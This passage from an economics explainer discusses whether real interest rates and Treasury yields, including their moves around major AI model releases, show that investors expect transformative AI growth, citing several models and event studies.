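Rates have since risen, but by much less than that. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. The ten-year real rate was 2.95% in early December, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). Halperin thinks such rates rule out the possibility that investors confidently expect 30% growth in the near future,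 but he says it would be hard to tell whether they expect 5%.

They also can't rule out a modest chance of explosive growth. Suppose an extra dollar would be worth nothing to its recipient after either explosive growth or human extinction. A bond then has value only if neither happens, so a 10% chance of one or the other reduces its price by 10%. Spread over 30 years, that reduction changes the yearly rate only slightly.

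| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before a 30-year bond pays out | Increase in its real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

An increase of 0.4 points is hard to distinguish from the effects of other upward pressures on rates. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) shows that the increase in ten-year rates between late February and September 2026 was mostly in real rates, not in expected inflation. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson 2026) links the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* also attributes the rise in yields to technology companies' borrowing. That borrowing shows the companies expect profits, but it would raise rates even if nobody else expected to become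 richer.

Wachter and Wachter's own model predicts only a small rise in the safe real interest rate. If people are moderately averse to risk, the rate goes up by about 0.2 percentage points in the moderate scenario and by 0.5 or 0.6 in the singularity scenario. The rise is small because higher expected growth discourages saving, while uncertainty about whether the booms will come encourages it. Today's rates are therefore compatible with all three scenarios.

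Some economists doubt that rates would rise at all. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which people differ and AI can do most human work. In this model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero. This could happen if, for example, the gains went mainly to shareholders, because workers who feared for their wages would then save more in safe bonds.

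Bond prices around AI announcements point in the same unexpected direction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

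In the simplest theory, the average release reduced either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for good news about AI to make investors expect less growth. Investors may instead have seen a lower chance of disaster, but Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which of the two changed. They also discuss explanations in which expected growth doesn't fall. For example, wealthy people, who save a lot, may receive most of the gains and put some of them into safe bonds.

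Government debt may also become safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether falling yields mean lower expected growth. Faster growth would make the debt easier to repay, so investors who expect AI to succeed might accept a lower yield. Wachter and Wachter calculate that 2 extra percentage points of growth a year for 30 years would reduce US government debt from about 120% of GDP to 65%. They estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in rates.

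The pattern itself is also uncertain. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) confirms that yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of a proprietary model. But they rose by about as much around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across both kinds, the cumulative effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Yields may have risen because open models would spread the gains more widely, giving more people a reason to save less, but the releases may also have coincided with other news.

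The price of insurance against a US government default would help test whether yields fall because the debt has become safer. If so, the insurance should get cheaper when a major proprietary model comes out. If yields fall because wealthy people are saving more, its price needn't change.
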